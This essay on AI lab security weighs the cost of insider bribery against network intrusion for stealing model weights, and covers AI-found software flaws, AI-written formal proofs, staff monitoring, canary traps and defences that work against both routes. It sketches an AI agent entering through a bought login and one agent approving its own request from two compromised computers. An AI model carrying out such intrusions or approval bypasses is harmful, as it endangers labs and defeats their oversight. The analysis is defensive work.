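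No lab has published figures like these. The closest public estimate is a ranking by Gekker and colleagues, who scored cost-effectiveness by combining expert ratings of a measure's importance with how hard it would be and how much others were already doing. Government-style background checks for lab staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness but missed the top ten for importance. Mathematical proofs of security properties ranked ninth for importance but missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Neither result makes a strong case for moving money in either direction. The workshop that scored the options had only 14 participants, and they were setting priorities for the whole field, including governments, rather than dividing one company's budget.

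### When an insider opens the door for AI

An attacker can also combine the two routes. An employee who would never copy model weights might sell a password. Selling a password is a smaller step and takes no skill, and the employee can claim afterwards that someone tricked them into revealing it.

Suppose each approach to a support worker costs $50,000 and one in ten produces a working login, so a login costs $500,000 on average. Using an AI agent to try to reach the weights from that account costs another $500,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. If the attacker loses the login after each failure, a success costs an average of ($0.5 million + $0.5 million) / 0.3, or about $3.3 million. That is far below the $20 million for an insider working alone and the $50 million for hacking a well-defended lab from outside.

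The lab can interfere at either step. Doubling the price of a login would raise the attacker's cost to $5 million, while halving the agent's chance of success once it is inside would raise it to $6.7 million. Halving the chance at the last step always doubles the cost of everything before it, whereas doubling the login price affects only part of the total. This favours protection inside the network, though the lab still has to compare what the two defences cost.

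A budget is hard to divide into "human" and "technical" halves because some technical defences also protect against bribery. Splitting the network into sealed sections, for example, may reduce the value of a bribe more than better interviews with the staff who might take one. A lab that spends everything on its outer defences has neither protection against an attacker who bypasses them with a purchased login.

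### Whether AI is making software harder to attack

The argument for shifting effort towards the human routes depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied a version of this question in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), years before AI could do routine intrusion work. In their simple model, a system contains a fixed number of unknown flaws, attackers and defenders each find some at random, and an attacker can use only those the defenders have missed.

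If there are ten flaws and each side finds *x* of them, the attacker has *x*(10 − *x*)/10 usable flaws on average. That is 1.6 when each side finds two, 2.5 at five, 1.6 again at eight, and zero at ten. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border, where half a wall is much less than half as useful as a whole one because an army can go around it.

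Two of the model's assumptions matter a lot here. The first is that no new flaws appear over time, but real companies write new code every day. The second is that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders.

The model also assumes that defenders fix whatever they find, which looks like its least realistic assumption. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of the flaws, or 6% (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's count had risen to 5,087 reported and 629 patched, or about 12%. The share patched had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

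At the end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, both sides have found all ten flaws and the attacker has none left to use. If defenders fixed only 12% of the flaws they found, the attacker would still have nearly nine.

That is too pessimistic for an AI lab. Many of the reports are recent, and volunteers need time to respond. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November count leaves out many duplicates that earlier counts included, so the comparison with May is only approximate. A lab has paid engineers, can fix its own code, and may have better models than its attackers. But it also runs a lot of software that other people maintain. For flaws in that software, it has to wait for a patch, write its own or stop using the program.

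### Proofs instead of patches

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified. It can rule out particular kinds of flaw, whereas finding flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. Verification used to take experts years, so few companies tried it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Developers normally test these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem restated the expected result of each test as a mathematical claim about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate program, Rocq, checked it.

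The proofs cover 239 of these tests and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that the program won't crash or misuse memory on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Ordinary testing couldn't establish this, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

The guarantee covers only specified ways into each library and programs that do one thing at a time. It also assumes a RISC-V processor, while most servers use x86 chips. That last gap is already closing. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the whole run of an x86 program on Linux.

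A correct proof can also miss the problem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified compression program exposed a memory error in the underlying software, which the proof had assumed was correct. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their company sells expertise in making those decisions, but the compression example supports their argument.

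People may also not use the verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists this as one of three reasons formal verification is rare, along with missing tools and high costs. AI mainly reduces the costs. Adoption should be easier for a lab than for the internet as a whole, since a lab can order its own engineers to switch.

All this is good evidence that the most exposed pieces of a lab's software could become much harder to attack within a few years, but not that a whole lab already has. The login bypass that criminals built with AI's help in 2026 relied on a flaw in a program's logic, and a proof that the program never crashes would not have ruled it out. Proofs about software also don't stop someone with a valid password from logging in. For now, the second row of the table looks closer to the truth than the third.

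Defences that depend on people may never reach the safe end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Their model would need changing to cover social engineering, which they left for future work. A software flaw stays fixed once it is patched, but an employee who turns down a bribe this year may accept one next year after a divorce or a missed promotion. If networks become very secure, the human routes could remain the main danger for a long time.

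### Starting the slow measures early

A lab can install a patch in hours, but the secure buildings and staff vetting required at RAND's higher security levels can take years. Gekker and colleagues expect that reaching SL5 would take more than five years.

So a lab shouldn't wait for proof that insiders have become the cheaper route for attackers. If its network became hard to attack in two years and a vetting programme took three, the lab would be exposed to insiders for a year. Preparing is much less burdensome than imposing every restriction now. A lab can design a secure building, train investigators and ask the government what help it would provide, all without introducing measures such as bag searches.

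On present evidence, most of the urgent money should go to network security, but labs should also start planning early for the human routes. They can do both because planning costs little compared with the measures themselves.

### What monitoring staff costs

RAND's measures against insider threats quickly become intrusive as the security level (SL) rises. At SL3, software learns each employee's normal behaviour and flags anything unusual, and the company spot-checks whether people follow the rules. At SL4, employees report certain personal relationships, submit publications for review and are screened when they leave a secure area. SL5 may include on-site living quarters.

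The most obvious drawback is lost collaboration. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, which compartments are meant to prevent. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel security can slow research and put off talented applicants. If new rules slowed 3,000 employees by 2%, and each employee's work was worth $1 million a year, the lab would lose $60 million a year. If each percentage-point cut in the yearly risk of theft is worth $20 million, the rules would have to cut that risk by three points to break even.

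A lab can avoid most of this cost by restricting fewer people. The same slowdown for the 100 employees who know the most valuable methods would cost $2 million. Sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it, which RAND recommends at SL2 and above, costs even less. But the lab has to decide in advance which methods are most valuable, and researchers may not know that until months after they have told everyone about them.

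Suspicion of foreign-born employees could do more lasting damage. US government clearance investigators look closely at foreign contacts and travel, and AI labs employ many people who grew up abroad. Screening for relatives abroad would flag much of a research team, nearly all of them innocent. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. The department's national security chief said the programme had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

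A lab can't ignore that some employees have family abroad, because a government can threaten those relatives. But a threatened employee is also the person best placed to warn the lab, and is unlikely to do so if it would lead to an investigation and a lost job. It is better for labs to monitor everyone's actions under the same rules and promise help to anyone who reports pressure. For example, Google could see that Linwei Ding was uploading files to a personal account without knowing where he was born.

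Monitoring may also deter whistleblowers. One of RAND's SL4 measures is the canary trap, in which a company plants false details in a document to reveal who leaked it. The company can give each reader a slightly different version, and eight small either-or changes are enough to tell 256 readers apart. If the document appears in a newspaper, the company can tell whose copy it was, whether that reader was a spy or an employee exposing a safety problem.

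RAND's list of security measures also includes whistleblower protection, at SL2. An employee who can raise a problem safely has less reason to send files to a journalist. An internal hotline is not enough when the complaint is about the people who run it, so employees need someone outside management to go to, and security staff shouldn't be able to see who has done so. A lab could also use canary traps only in documents about training methods, not in safety reports.

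Finally, the records themselves are dangerous, because a file listing employees' debts, affairs and relatives abroad is what a blackmailer would most want. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A lab that collects the same kind of information to protect itself against recruiters gives hackers a new target, and they could pass what they steal to recruiters. The lab should therefore collect less, delete it sooner and keep it apart from ordinary personnel files.

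### What RAND's experts disagreed about

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed that a lab should invest in monitoring behaviour and in managing how people leave. They also largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but argued about the expensive measures at higher levels.

Intelligence veterans and cybersecurity experts disagree about physical protection, perhaps partly because they imagine different attackers. A criminal gang is unlikely to reconstruct what's on a screen from its radio emissions when it could buy a password, but a state might try it after finding the network and the staff well protected.

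Experts disagreed more sharply about productivity. Those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would greatly reduce productivity, and those who stressed this loss mostly accepted the need for security. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the loss. More evidence about AI hackers won't fully settle that, because the answer also depends on how valuable a particular secret is and who wants it. The study also included very little input from the AI researchers who would have to work under these rules.

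### Measures that help against both

A lab that is unsure which route is cheapest can start with defences that raise the cost of both.

| Measure | Against hackers | Against insiders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Fewer accounts worth stealing | Fewer people worth bribing | Work stops if the wrong person is away |
| Two-person approval | One stolen account is not enough | One disloyal employee is not enough | Approvers who agree out of habit |
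| Egress limits | Slow the theft of weights | Slow it for insiders using the network | Useless for training methods |
| Compulsory leave | Reveals accounts that stay active | Interrupts a cover-up | Short thefts finish before it starts |

Cutting the number of people with access is the simplest measure. Attackers may then concentrate on those who still have access, so the lab has to protect them better than before.

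Two-person approval can do much more, depending on whether a failed approach to a second employee exposes the first recruit. In the earlier example, one insider costs $20 million on average. If the first recruit stays undetected while the attacker looks for a second, the pair costs $40 million on average. If any failed approach exposes the first recruit, the attacker has to start again, and the average cost rises to $420 million (($20 million + $1 million) / 0.05). A lab gets most of this benefit only if employees report suspicious offers at once and the lab investigates them quickly.

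To stop a hacker, the second approval has to come from a separate device. Otherwise, an AI agent that controls both employees' computers could make a request from one and approve it from the other. Requiring each person to touch their own hardware key makes this much harder, though a tired approver may still touch the key without reading the request.

Egress limits slow hackers and insiders alike, but only over the network, so they belong together with RAND's SL3 ban on removable storage.

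Compulsory leave is a less obvious choice. RAND places it at SL4, along with rotating people between duties, because problems often surface when the usual person is away. An employee who has to hide altered logs every day can't do so while on leave without access to the system. If the account stays busy during that leave, somebody else is probably using it. Staff might also like compulsory leave more than most of RAND's other SL4 recommendations.
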